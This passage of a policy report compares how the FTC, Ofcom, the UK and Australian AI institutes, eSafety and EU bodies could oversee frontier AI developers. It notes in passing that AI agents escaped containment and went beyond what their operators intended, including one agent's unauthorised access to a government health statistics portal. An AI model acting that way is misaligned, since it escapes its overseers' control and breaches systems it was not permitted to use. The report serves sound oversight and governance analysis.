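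The statement may have little effect on the states. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) noted that the FTC acknowledged that its founding act has no express provision for preempting state law. The International Center for Law & Economics told the agency that the established forms of implied preemption, in which a court infers that Congress meant to displace state law, fit the act poorly. *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (Jung, 2026) had raised a similar doubt in February. Jung works for TechFreedom, which is usually sceptical of state technology rules.

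The FTC's statement does not seem to target developers' ordinary safety work. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) read it as raising no objection to a model that blocks illegal content or helps prevent cyberattacks. State frontier laws on safety frameworks and incident reports should also be less exposed than Colorado's was, since they do not dictate a model's answers. But the president could still have the FTC write a legal argument against another state law.

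### Investigations and free speech

Control over the FTC matters more when the agency judges speech. In 2004 the commission declined to challenge Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". Its chairman, Timothy Muris, said that assessing news content was a task for the American people, not a government agency, as Techdirt recalled in its criticism of the AI statement. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) similarly argued in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

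Courts have already considered whether the current FTC used an investigation to punish a critic. Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, reported in 2023 that X had shown major brands' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. In May 2025 the FTC demanded documents from the group as part of an inquiry into advertising boycotts. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan issued an injunction blocking the demand that August, finding that the FTC had probably retaliated against Media Matters for journalism protected by the First Amendment. In October an appeals panel refused to suspend the injunction while the agency appealed. These rulings were preliminary and concerned a publisher, not an AI developer, but they show that a court can stop an FTC inquiry early if the target produces good evidence of retaliation.

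The case also involved X, which is one of Elon Musk's companies, as is the frontier AI developer xAI. Musk was serving in the Trump administration when the FTC sent its demand.

### Presidential control and a government contractor

Bedoya complained about the removals, saying Trump wanted an FTC that would help the president's "golfing buddies", according to Fox Business' *Former Senate attorney confirmed to FTC*. Critics argue that a regulator must be able to act against companies the president likes or needs. Defenders reply that an agency with so much power should answer to someone the public elected. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, a commentary for the conservative Daily Signal, Smith (2026) stressed that the ruling applies to any president, so a Democrat could use the same authority to replace Ferguson.

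If FTC staff found evidence that xAI had published a safety policy for its models and then ignored it, the agency could investigate whether the company had deceived customers. The president directs the FTC and also two departments with ties to xAI. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, along with similar contracts for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Justice Department later supported xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado law.

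The staff would need the commissioners' approval to sue. If the White House objected, both commissioners would know that they could be fired for voting to proceed. Under the old law, they could have voted to sue and stayed in office. That protection had limits, because the president chose the chair, who could stall a case, and a minority of two could not open one by itself. But the majority could defy the president, and a member of the minority could object publicly if the agency dropped a case for poor reasons.

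Defenders can point to an advantage in the same example. If the military depends on a model that the FTC considers unsafe or falsely advertised, someone has to decide which concern should prevail, and an elected president has a better claim to do so than five commissioners whom few voters could name. Roberts borrowed a related argument from Alexander Hamilton, who warned that divided leadership tends to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility". If the president alone controls the FTC, the president cannot blame the commissioners for a bad decision.

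Companies and voters can hold the president responsible for a visible decision, such as blocking the release of a major model, but not for an abandoned investigation they never hear about. Courts offer little help, since they rarely review an agency's choice not to enforce the law. They can protect a company from an abusive inquiry, as they protected Media Matters, but they are unlikely to order the FTC to open an investigation.

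So far, presidential control has not made the FTC uniformly lenient toward large companies. Godoy listed Uber, Amazon and Live Nation among the companies it has sued over alleged deception during Mufarrige's tenure. Amazon develops AI models and sells cloud computing to the government. Ferguson has also questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. It is less clear from these examples how the FTC would handle a case that threatened a model the Pentagon was using.

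A contractor that had quarrelled with the administration would have the opposite worry. The president could cancel its contracts, have the Justice Department oppose it in court and direct the FTC to investigate it, all at once. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, acknowledged this kind of danger. *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) notes his observation that the Court had reduced the agencies' independence but not their powers, and that a president's combined authority may be "greater than the sum of its parts". Secret access to a developer's unreleased models would make such an inquiry especially threatening.

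Congress could still restrain the president. The Congressional Research Service suggested requiring a minimum number of commissioners for any action, or a supermajority vote that needs support from the minority party. A quorum of four would prevent the present commission from acting. Either rule would make it harder to use the FTC as a weapon, but it would also slow the agency in an emergency, and neither could force it to investigate a favoured company. Requiring the FTC to publish its reasons for closing any inquiry into a frontier developer would do more to address such favouritism, because voters and Congress could examine the decision. Passing such rules could be difficult, since a president may veto a law that weakens presidential control. Gorsuch expected that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take back the agencies' powers.

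## Ofcom and the UK AI Security Institute

In Britain, separate bodies hold the powers and the expertise needed to oversee frontier AI. Ofcom can investigate and fine online services under the Online Safety Act, but Parliament designed the Act mainly for social networks and search engines. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, often before their release, but cannot order a developer to do anything. Ministers have been considering whether to give AISI legal powers since 2024, and in autumn 2026 two parliamentary committees pressed for new AI rules.

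### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

Parliament passed the Act in 2023, but the government had introduced the bill before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Its main categories (user-to-user services, search services and pornography sites) reflect the internet of that time. Ofcom explained in December 2025 that the rules apply to a chatbot only if it fits one of these categories or is part of a service that does.

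| Type of chatbot | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Built into a social network | Yes | It is part of a user-to-user service |
| Lets users share its text or images with each other | Yes | It is a user-to-user service |
| Searches several websites or databases for its answers | Yes | It is a search service |
| Can generate pornography | Yes | Its provider must use effective age checks |
| Does none of these things | No | It fits none of the definitions |

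The last chatbot falls outside the law because it passes nothing between users. The company's software writes the answer, and only the person who asked sees it. A law about material that people post or find does not obviously cover such conversations, even though they can do serious harm. Ofcom cited reports of chatbots that had encouraged people to injure or kill themselves.

The gap is probably narrower than it appears for the best-known products, because many of them now search the web. But a developer could offer the same model in two chatbots, one with web search and one without, and have duties only for the first.

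Many of the people affected are children. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that about two thirds of adults also use chatbots, and that both groups turn to them for companionship. A companion chatbot can work without searching the web or connecting its users to each other.

### The two Acts of 2026

Ofcom acknowledged that it lacked sufficient powers over the image tool in Grok, xAI's chatbot, and ministers then moved to close the gap. In March 2026 the AI minister told Parliament that the government had tabled an amendment to protect users from illegal content on chatbots (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The amendment became part of the Crime and Policing Act, which received royal assent at the end of April along with the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act. *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), a guide by the law firm Stephenson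 Harwood, explains how each Act changes the Online Safety Act.

The Crime and Policing Act inserts a new section 216A, which allows the secretary of state to extend the Online Safety Act, by regulations, to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content. The regulations must aim to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences", the crimes that the Online Safety Act treats most strictly. A company that broke the extended rules could be fined up to 10 percent of its global revenue.

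The same Act criminalises making, adapting or supplying a nudification tool, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images shared without consent. Britain has gone further than the United States, where the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not ban these tools.

Section 216A does not cover chatbot advice that is dangerous but legal. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act deals with part of the problem by limiting children's access. Its new section 214A lets ministers require particular services to exclude children under a set age, or to restrict certain features with measures such as curfews and screen-time limits. Ministers can also change the age, now 13, at which a child can consent to a company's use of their data, and set different ages for different kinds of service.

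Neither section changes a chatbot company's duties until ministers make regulations. A chatbot that was outside the Online Safety Act in December 2025 remains outside it until they use section 216A. In June 2026 Ofcom was still working with the government to make sure the planned rules would be workable. On children's access, the government had to produce a progress report before 29 July 2026 and then make regulations within 12 months, so those rules could arrive as late as July 2027.

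Section 216A could bring British content law closer to frontier oversight, because the priority offences include terrorism. Ministers could conceivably require a provider to assess whether its chatbot would help someone plan an attack, including one with a biological weapon. Such an assessment would overlap with the risk assessments that frontier developers already write. But the section applies to internet services, so it would be poorly suited to a model that only the developer's own staff use. It would also do little about an accident like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July.

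### Ofcom's technical capacity

Ofcom regulates phone networks, broadcasting, post and radio spectrum as well as online safety. In its annual AI strategy, published in June, Ofcom (2026) reported that many of its technical experts work on online safety. They do some of their research in the Online Safety Technology Lab, a partly physical and partly digital facility where staff test safety tools, such as content moderation systems, instead of relying on vendors' descriptions.

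Ofcom's work on watermarks is a good example of what its technologists do. A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI developer adds to an image so that software can later recognise the image as AI-made. A platform could use it to label a deepfake, but the method fails if someone can remove the pattern and keep the picture. Ofcom's staff tested how far they could remove the marks made by several common watermarking schemes. *The Attribution Toolkit*, Ofcom's discussion paper on the findings, identified resistance to tampering as something developers need to improve.

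An earlier paper listed a dozen measures against deepfakes, from filters on a model's output to lower search rankings for sites that host the images. Ofcom used this research to compare ways of preventing deepfake advertisements while drafting a code of practice on fraudulent advertising.

Ofcom also runs behavioural experiments. According to its *Safety technology* page, it published a randomised trial in July 2026 on whether children and adults keep protective default settings on social media. A company may argue that offering the right controls keeps its users safe, and a trial like this gives Ofcom its own evidence on whether people use them.

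The watermark experiment resembles frontier testing in that staff tried to defeat a safeguard and recorded how well it held. However, they needed only images and ordinary software, not access to a developer's unreleased model or the knowledge of virology or hacking that would help them recognise a dangerous answer. Ofcom's other AI projects in 2026, on subjects such as AI-generated search results, customer service in telecoms and trust in chatbots, mostly concern products that the public already uses.

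### The AI Security Institute

The government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The technology secretary renamed it in February 2025, writing in a letter that the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications (Kyle, 2025). The letter's examples included chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, but also fraud and child sexual abuse, so AISI and Ofcom cover some of the same harms. However, Ofcom is a statutory regulator at arm's length from ministers, while AISI is a research organisation inside a government department.

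AISI's best-known work is testing models before release. The developer agrees to share a new model, AISI's researchers look for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, and the developer decides what to do about the results. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credited these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI has also persuaded skilled engineers to join the civil service for less than companies would pay them. Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, has users in several other national institutes, including the one in the United States.

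In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI's research, model testing and work on technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute also has more than £15 million in grant funding for outside research. The October package included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. AISI tests both companies' models, so the government now depends on them for access to the models and for a large contribution to another of its laboratories.

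Access became a problem in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, gives the explanation as "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The Trump administration had reversed its request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

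Cavanaugh and Camilleri calculate that the interruption lasted 17 days, more than half of the thirty-day testing period in Demis Hassabis's plan for a US standards body. Even a short dispute could therefore leave a tester with too little time to finish before a release. AISI had no legal power to insist. A British statute would have given it that power, but the companies would then have faced opposite demands from two governments, and they have more to fear from their home government.

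AISI's own record on openness and containment also matters, because a regulator would have to enforce both. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting requested in July was still unconfirmed almost two months later. AISI gave evidence in public on 13 October, after the committee had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with the institute. The AI minister's September statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), named AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic as having reported incidents in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. Reporting its own incident counts in AISI's favour, but if it became responsible for developers' containment, someone else would have to inspect AISI's own.

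### How the two bodies divide the work

In 2026, Anthropic's preview of Claude Mythos caused widespread concern about the model's hacking abilities, which AISI evaluated. In response, Ofcom coordinated with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on cyber defence, to tell the companies Ofcom regulates what frontier AI meant for their security. Ofcom sent a letter to communications providers, and in September it began asking the industry how AI could help defend critical networks.

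This cooperation on a severe risk was useful, but it owed little to Ofcom's content-harm mandate. Ofcom has telecoms security duties under the Communications Act 2003, which Parliament strengthened in 2021. The letter drew on Ofcom's relationships with network operators and was addressed to the potential victims of an attack. None of the three bodies had the power to make Anthropic change the model or delay its release.

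Ofcom has said that it exchanges knowledge with AISI on shared interests, including AI safety. Ofcom's strategy cites AISI's tests as evidence of how quickly models' cyber skills have improved. Ofcom therefore doesn't need to run the same tests, but it gains little practice in judging whether AISI's results are right. In return, it can offer AISI years of experience in turning technical findings into rules that companies must follow.

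Ofcom has more to contribute on standards. It takes a leading role in representing Britain at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and sits on a European committee that writes standards for the telecoms side of AI security. It follows this standards work with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI knows more about evaluating models, but Ofcom understands how standards bodies reach agreement. A test method may need those bodies' approval before companies in several countries will accept it.

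A cyber security and resilience bill that was before Parliament in June would give Ofcom new responsibilities for data centres, where developers train and run frontier models. This would involve Ofcom more closely in the AI industry's infrastructure, but securing a data centre is a different task from deciding whether a model inside it is dangerous.

### Plans for an AI bill

The Labour government that took office in 2024 had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told tech executives that a coming AI bill would focus on large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT. The bill would also turn AISI into an arm's-length body, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. In March 2025, a written answer about regulatory powers for AISI still described legislation as the government's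 ambition (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

By July the emphasis had changed. When asked about statutory powers for the institute, Clark (2025) answered in *AI Security Institute* that expert regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". Lloyd (2025) repeated this position for the government in the House of Lords in October, when asked about binding regulatory functions (*AI Security Institute*). A year later, after a change of prime minister and a summer of incidents with AI agents, Breese (2026) found in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

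There are good reasons to regulate AI at the point of use. The same model can draft a shopping list or help a doctor make a diagnosis, and a medical regulator knows more than an AI specialist about what could go wrong in a hospital. But companies that use a model often cannot inspect or change it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to these companies. The committee wanted responsibility to lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. The objection to regulating at the point of use is stronger still for severe risks, since a model can cause damage during training or testing, before it is deployed.

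### Three ways to assign frontier oversight

The closest thing to official support for **extending Ofcom's role** is the government's preference for using existing regulators, and section 216A is already in line with this approach. Ofcom has investigators, lawyers and a statutory power to fine, and it was the first national regulator to open a formal investigation into Grok. Its legal separation from ministers would also be valuable in a dispute over a model the government was using; the FTC has now lost comparable protection.

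Ofcom's usual approach would need to change, however. It regulates with "a bias against intervention" and tells companies that they can deploy AI without its approval if they are confident they can do so responsibly. That suits a phone company introducing a customer service tool, but the overseer of a frontier model might have to examine the evidence before release and refuse permission. Parliament could write different principles for frontier AI, but Ofcom would then have to apply opposite approaches to companies such as Google, which both runs a search engine and develops models. Ofcom would also have to recruit the kind of specialists that AISI already employs.

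The campaign group ControlAI proposes making AISI an independent regulator under the technology department, with statutory powers to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. This would give legal authority to the body that already has the expertise. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues that AISI does not currently protect the public, because it can only advise developers.

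Giving AISI authority over developers could change its work. Developers let its researchers look for weaknesses partly because the researchers cannot punish them for what they find. With fines at stake, a company's lawyers would have reason to limit every answer to what the statute required. Cavanaugh and Camilleri raise a separate concern about overstretching AISI's technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset. They would prefer AISI to help private firms become trusted evaluators, which the national accreditation service could then certify. That could increase the number of testers, but the firms would still need access to the models.

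Parliament could also divide the job by giving AISI a legal right to access models and having it pass its findings to Ofcom, which would decide whether to act. In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of such a right separately from the lack of a power to halt deployment. Dividing the job would keep AISI's researchers out of enforcement, although companies would still know that their answers might reach Ofcom. Ofcom would also need to employ enough experts to defend a decision in court. The committee's proposed legal duty on developers to prevent harm would suit this arrangement, because Ofcom already enforces similarly broad duties against online platforms.

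The Joint Committee on Human Rights is the most prominent supporter of creating a new body. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the committee found many regulators dealing with some AI harms but no single body coordinating them, and that it wants one that covers the entire AI supply chain. However, the committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, not a laboratory's unreleased models.

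Other proposals are closer to frontier oversight. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, recommends a flexible regulator that would apply principles instead of detailed rules to the development of the most advanced AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* is more cautious. It accepts that a specialist frontier regulator may eventually be needed, but notes that safety standards are immature and that people disagree about when to legislate. Until then, ministers could hold the powers themselves. That would be quicker than setting up an agency, but it would leave politicians deciding which companies could release a model.

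A new regulator could have the right powers from its first day, and nobody would expect it to take down offensive posts as well. But it would need a statute, premises, secure computers and staff, and many of the suitable people in government already work at AISI. Moving them would weaken the institute just when the regulator most needed its results. Turning AISI into the new body would avoid this, and in practice ControlAI's plan and a specialist frontier regulator could end up much the same.

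### Burnham's position

Business Quarter reported in December 2026, in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British bill. In a statement published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

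There is a practical argument for this order. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make access for AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might then release the model elsewhere first. A rule shared by the G20 countries would make that much harder. However, the compact would need American support to have much effect on the leading developers, and in September the American government asked them to keep their models from AISI. While the negotiations continue, AISI will still test only what the companies choose to share.

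## Australia's eSafety Commissioner

Britain is still deciding who should have legal power over frontier developers. Australia's government announced in November 2026 that it would create a new regulator for this instead of giving the job to eSafety, its online safety agency. By then eSafety had already made four chatbot companies explain how they trained and tested their models, and Parliament was about to pass a much broader law on chatbots for eSafety to enforce.

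### The office and its powers

eSafety opened in 2015 with a mandate limited to children. A single official, the eSafety Commissioner, holds its legal powers. Julie Inman Grant held the post when the agency began its work on chatbots. A lone commissioner can act faster than the FTC's commissioners, who have to vote, but has no colleagues who can publish a dissent. The staff come from the Australian Communications and Media Authority, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms. In its 2023 budget the government raised eSafety's base funding from A$10.3 million to A$42.5 million a year, to pay for all its work and not only AI.

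Under the Online Safety Act 2021, the commissioner can order a platform, or the person who posted the material, to remove non-consensual intimate images, child abuse material and serious cyberbullying, usually within 24 hours. The commissioner can also issue a notice requiring a company to report, once or repeatedly, on how it meets the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations, and can publish summaries of the answers.

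Companies must also follow codes that industry groups draft and the commissioner registers, and standards that the commissioner writes. A company that ignores a direction to comply risks civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million, according to eSafety. The commissioner has to ask a court to impose civil penalties, and the process can take a long time. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfake pornography of Australian women, almost two years after eSafety began the case.

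### Action against nudification tools

In September 2025, eSafety formally warned a British company whose nudification services attracted about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. People had used the services to make fake images of Australian schoolchildren. Board Stewardship's *Australia Issues Legal Notices To AI Firms Under Online Safety Act* describes the warning as enforcement for violating online safety standards. The company blocked Australian users that November.

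eSafety could object to what the software produced, because its standards apply to services that generate images as well as those that host them, whereas the FTC's warnings to similar sites concerned a missing removal form. eSafety also raised concerns with Hugging Face that people were using some of the models it hosts to make child abuse material. Hugging Face then changed its terms to require those who upload models to reduce that risk. eSafety has therefore acted closer to the source of the images than the FTC has under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, although the new terms do not make the models any less capable of producing them.

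### The notices to companion chatbot companies

On 16 October 2025 eSafety sent notices to the companies behind four companion apps: Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. It asked how they had protected children between July and September. A company that did not answer risked penalties of up to A$825,000 a day, according to Digital Watch's *Australia demands answers from AI chatbot providers over child safety*.

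eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* summarises the replies. None of the four had a reliable way to check a user's age. They depended on app store ratings or on users' own statements when they signed up. Three of the four did not direct users to help when they detected a prompt about self-harm.

| Company | Other gaps, July to September 2025 | Changes after the notice |
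|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Did not report new child abuse material found in prompts to the US clearing house for such reports | Introduced age checks and removed chat for under-18s |
| Chai | Did not check outputs across all its models | Limited chat to paying subscribers |
| Chub AI | Had no trust and safety staff; did not test all its models for weaknesses | Withdrew from Australia |
| Nomi | Had no trust and safety staff; suspended users for only seven days after repeated prompts for child abuse material | Promised further age checks and better detection |

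eSafety published these findings on 24 March 2026, just over five months after it sent the notices. The FTC took almost four years to publish its comparable study of social media companies.

eSafety considers the companies' changes positive developments, and it does not appear to have sought a court penalty against any of the four by early December 2026. It can't claim all the credit. Character.AI's owner was answering the FTC's questions about child safety in the same months, and a company may change a product for several reasons at once.

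Chub AI's withdrawal also shows why a remedy for content harm may fail against a severe risk. When a companion app is withdrawn from Australia, most children there are safer from it. But if a developer withdrew a frontier model, someone elsewhere could still use it to attack an Australian hospital or design a pathogen that spread to Australia.

### Evidence about models

In these notices, eSafety went beyond the usual questions about moderation and asked about training data and fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular purpose. It also asked whether each company carried out red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It distinguished between a model as its developer first released it, versions that companies or hobbyists had fine-tuned, and models a company had built for its own use.

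Those distinctions matter because a companion app may run several models, including some from other developers. Chub AI and Nomi did not red-team every model they used, so a company could have tested its text model but overlooked its image model. eSafety's staff have learned to ask what each model does, which the FTC does not need to know to enforce the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

However, eSafety based its findings on the companies' own answers, not on tests of their models. When a company admits it has no safety staff, it is probably telling the truth, because the admission hurts it. But companies have an incentive to exaggerate how well their filters work, so someone has to check by trying to defeat the filters, as Ofcom's staff did with watermarks.

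eSafety did collect its own evidence about users. In 2026 it surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 and found that 79 percent had used an AI assistant or companion. Only 8 percent had used a companion app, which eSafety estimated at about 200,000 children nationally. The survey helps it decide which harms deserve attention, but a frontier overseer could not learn much about a model's hacking skills by asking the public.

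The agency does not appear to publish how many machine-learning specialists it employs, if any. On the available evidence, it can question a company about a model but has not shown that it can evaluate the model itself. None of the four companies is a leading frontier developer. eSafety's contact with xAI over Grok was an exception, but it also began with sexual images.

### The Digital Duty of Care Act

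Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. The Act requires online services, including AI chatbots, to reduce the risk of harm before it occurs. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that the government first proposed a maximum penalty of A$109 million. The Greens, whose votes the government needed in the Senate, secured an increase to 5 percent of a company's global revenue.

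The chatbot companies had to answer eSafety's notices, but the Basic Online Safety Expectations did not bind them, whereas the new digital duty of care does. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* explains that services must address risks from their features and tools as well as their content. A chatbot's memory or tendency to flatter users could therefore fall within eSafety's remit even if no single message was unlawful.

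Kate Chaney, an independent MP, proposed an amendment that directly addresses how a model behaves. It would require services to protect children from chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) notes that the amendment covers only chatbots that do both. It does not stop children from using chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*.

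This duty will be hard to enforce without testing. Dependence develops over many conversations, so an investigator cannot prove it with one screenshot. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists "sock puppet identities" among the bill's provisions on research. These are fake accounts used to see how a service treats a certain kind of user. Someone posing as a lonely 13-year-old could talk to a chatbot for weeks and record whether it discouraged other friendships. This modest form of model evaluation would give eSafety evidence that did not come from the company.

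Some of the Act's powers were in force by early December. eSafety can now issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites designed or used mainly to generate fake nudes, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. In September 2025 it had to rely on a more general standard.

Like Britain's section 216A, the Act applies to online services, so it would do little about a model used only inside a company. The Act may also not last. ABC News quoted the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, promising to repeal it if the Liberal Party wins the 2028 election. The US ambassador warned that it would push platforms to censor lawful speech. If Parliament had put frontier duties in the same Act, the dispute over speech would have threatened them too.

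### The Australian AI Safety Institute

The government put its model testers in the Australian AI Safety Institute, which is separate from eSafety. It announced the institute in November 2025 as part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and pledged A$29.9 million, according to Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*. The institute began work on 2 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. Its funding is a small fraction of the extra money that Britain's institute received in October.

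The assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, told researchers that the new body tests AI models, helps regulators and other agencies respond to new risks, and represents Australia's interests in international discussions. The institute was already testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month, he said in *AI Safety Forum*. Its head is Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, and its team includes people who have worked at Google DeepMind and the British institute. The government does not appear to have published a staff count.

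The Australian institute has no power to demand a model or order changes. Charlton said it works closely with regulators "without being a regulator itself". So it depends on what developers and partner institutes choose to share, as AISI does in Britain.

The British and Australian institutes signed an agreement on 25 May 2026, a week before the Australian one opened. They will exchange information on frontier capabilities, share research findings and develop best practice for evaluations. Staff may also move between them, according to the UK Government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The agreement gives the new institute a quick way to acquire methods that others spent years developing, but it does not give Australia a right of access to any model. When AISI's testing was interrupted in September, Australia could not expect new results from it.

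The institute also partners with CSIRO, the national science agency, on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. It has worked with the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, to study how interactions among many AI agents can cause harm even if each agent works as designed. Both projects are much closer to frontier oversight than anything eSafety has done.

The institute and eSafety do not appear to have a formal agreement. Charlton named online safety as one of the fields where existing regulators would handle AI, so eSafety is one of the agencies the institute should support. eSafety does have an agreement with Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC. Under the *MOU between the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner and the eSafety Commissioner*, the two coordinate their activities and try to minimise duplication.

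A similar agreement with the institute could be more valuable. eSafety can compel a chatbot company to answer questions but may lack the engineers to check the answers. The institute has no power to compel anyone, but its engineers could do that checking. The two could agree in advance when the institute would test a product for eSafety and how much confidential material they could exchange. Their interests already overlap. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, reported that Conroy also planned to address immediate harms, with attention to the most marginalised people.

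### Existing regulators and a new one

The government dropped the plan for mandatory guardrails that eSafety had supported in 2024, along with proposals for a dedicated AI law and an independent regulator. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government relied instead on existing laws and promised to respond to problems as they arose.

Charlton defended the decision by arguing that AI will affect every part of society. He said regulators of medicines, workplaces and consumer products already understand their fields and can apply rules faster than a new body could. In July 2026 the Australian Government divided the work among its ministers in its *AI Consumer safety priorities*. The communications minister would lead on the duty of care and the attorney-general on privacy and automated decisions, while other ministers would handle workplaces and consumer law.

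As in Britain, this approach left nobody with authority over the developer of a frontier model. *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI*, a journalist's newsletter article, complained that the government had abandoned a regulator and offered an institute with "no real powers" and a modest budget. Charlton himself warned in his speech that by the time evidence of frontier risks was undeniable, it might be too late to get ahead of them. That warning is difficult to reconcile with a plan to respond to problems as they arise.

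The government changed its approach after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June 2026 to a government statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the government ordered a rapid review in September, after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The incident had little to do with eSafety's mandate, because the agent had not published an abusive image or harmed a child.

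On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced legislation for a frontier regulator. Every frontier AI company operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of its models, secure them throughout development and deployment, and quickly report incidents to the government. The regulator could impose significant penalties. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that developers would also have to carry out risk assessments. These duties cover most of frontier oversight, although the announcement left open how the regulator would supervise models that a company uses only internally.

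Australia has therefore kept its existing regulators for everyday uses of AI and chosen a specialist regulator for the developers of frontier models. The institute can supply people who test models, but it has never had to draft a binding notice, challenge an evasive answer or take a company to court. The new regulator will need some of that experience, and could recruit some of the eSafety investigators and lawyers who do this work regularly.

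The frontier regulator will also need to be independent of ministers who want the industry's investment. In July Albanese said the government was "serious about attracting frontier AI investment", according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, and announced an Office of AI in his own department to draft standards for the industry. If the regulator answered to the same department, officials trying to attract a developer's investment could also influence whether the regulator penalised that developer.

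## The European Commission's Digital Services Act teams and AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, oversees both online harms and frontier AI developers through one department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT). Australia will have a separate agency for each. The Commission's Digital Services Act teams and AI Office also both answer to Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, so if content regulation prepares officials for frontier oversight, the evidence should be easiest to find here.

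### The department and its staff

DG CONNECT had about 850 employees in 2025. One of its directorates enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA) where the concern is harm to society, such as risks to children or elections. Another handles the economic side of platform regulation, and a third is the AI Office. The DSA teams also get technical help from the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a group of specialists in the Joint Research Centre, which is a separate Commission department.

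The AI Office has six units, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. "Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety" are the two most concerned with enforcement. The others are "Excellence in AI and Robotics", "AI Innovation and Policy Coordination", "AI for Societal Good" and "AI in Health and Life Science". The office also has a lead scientific adviser and an adviser on international affairs.

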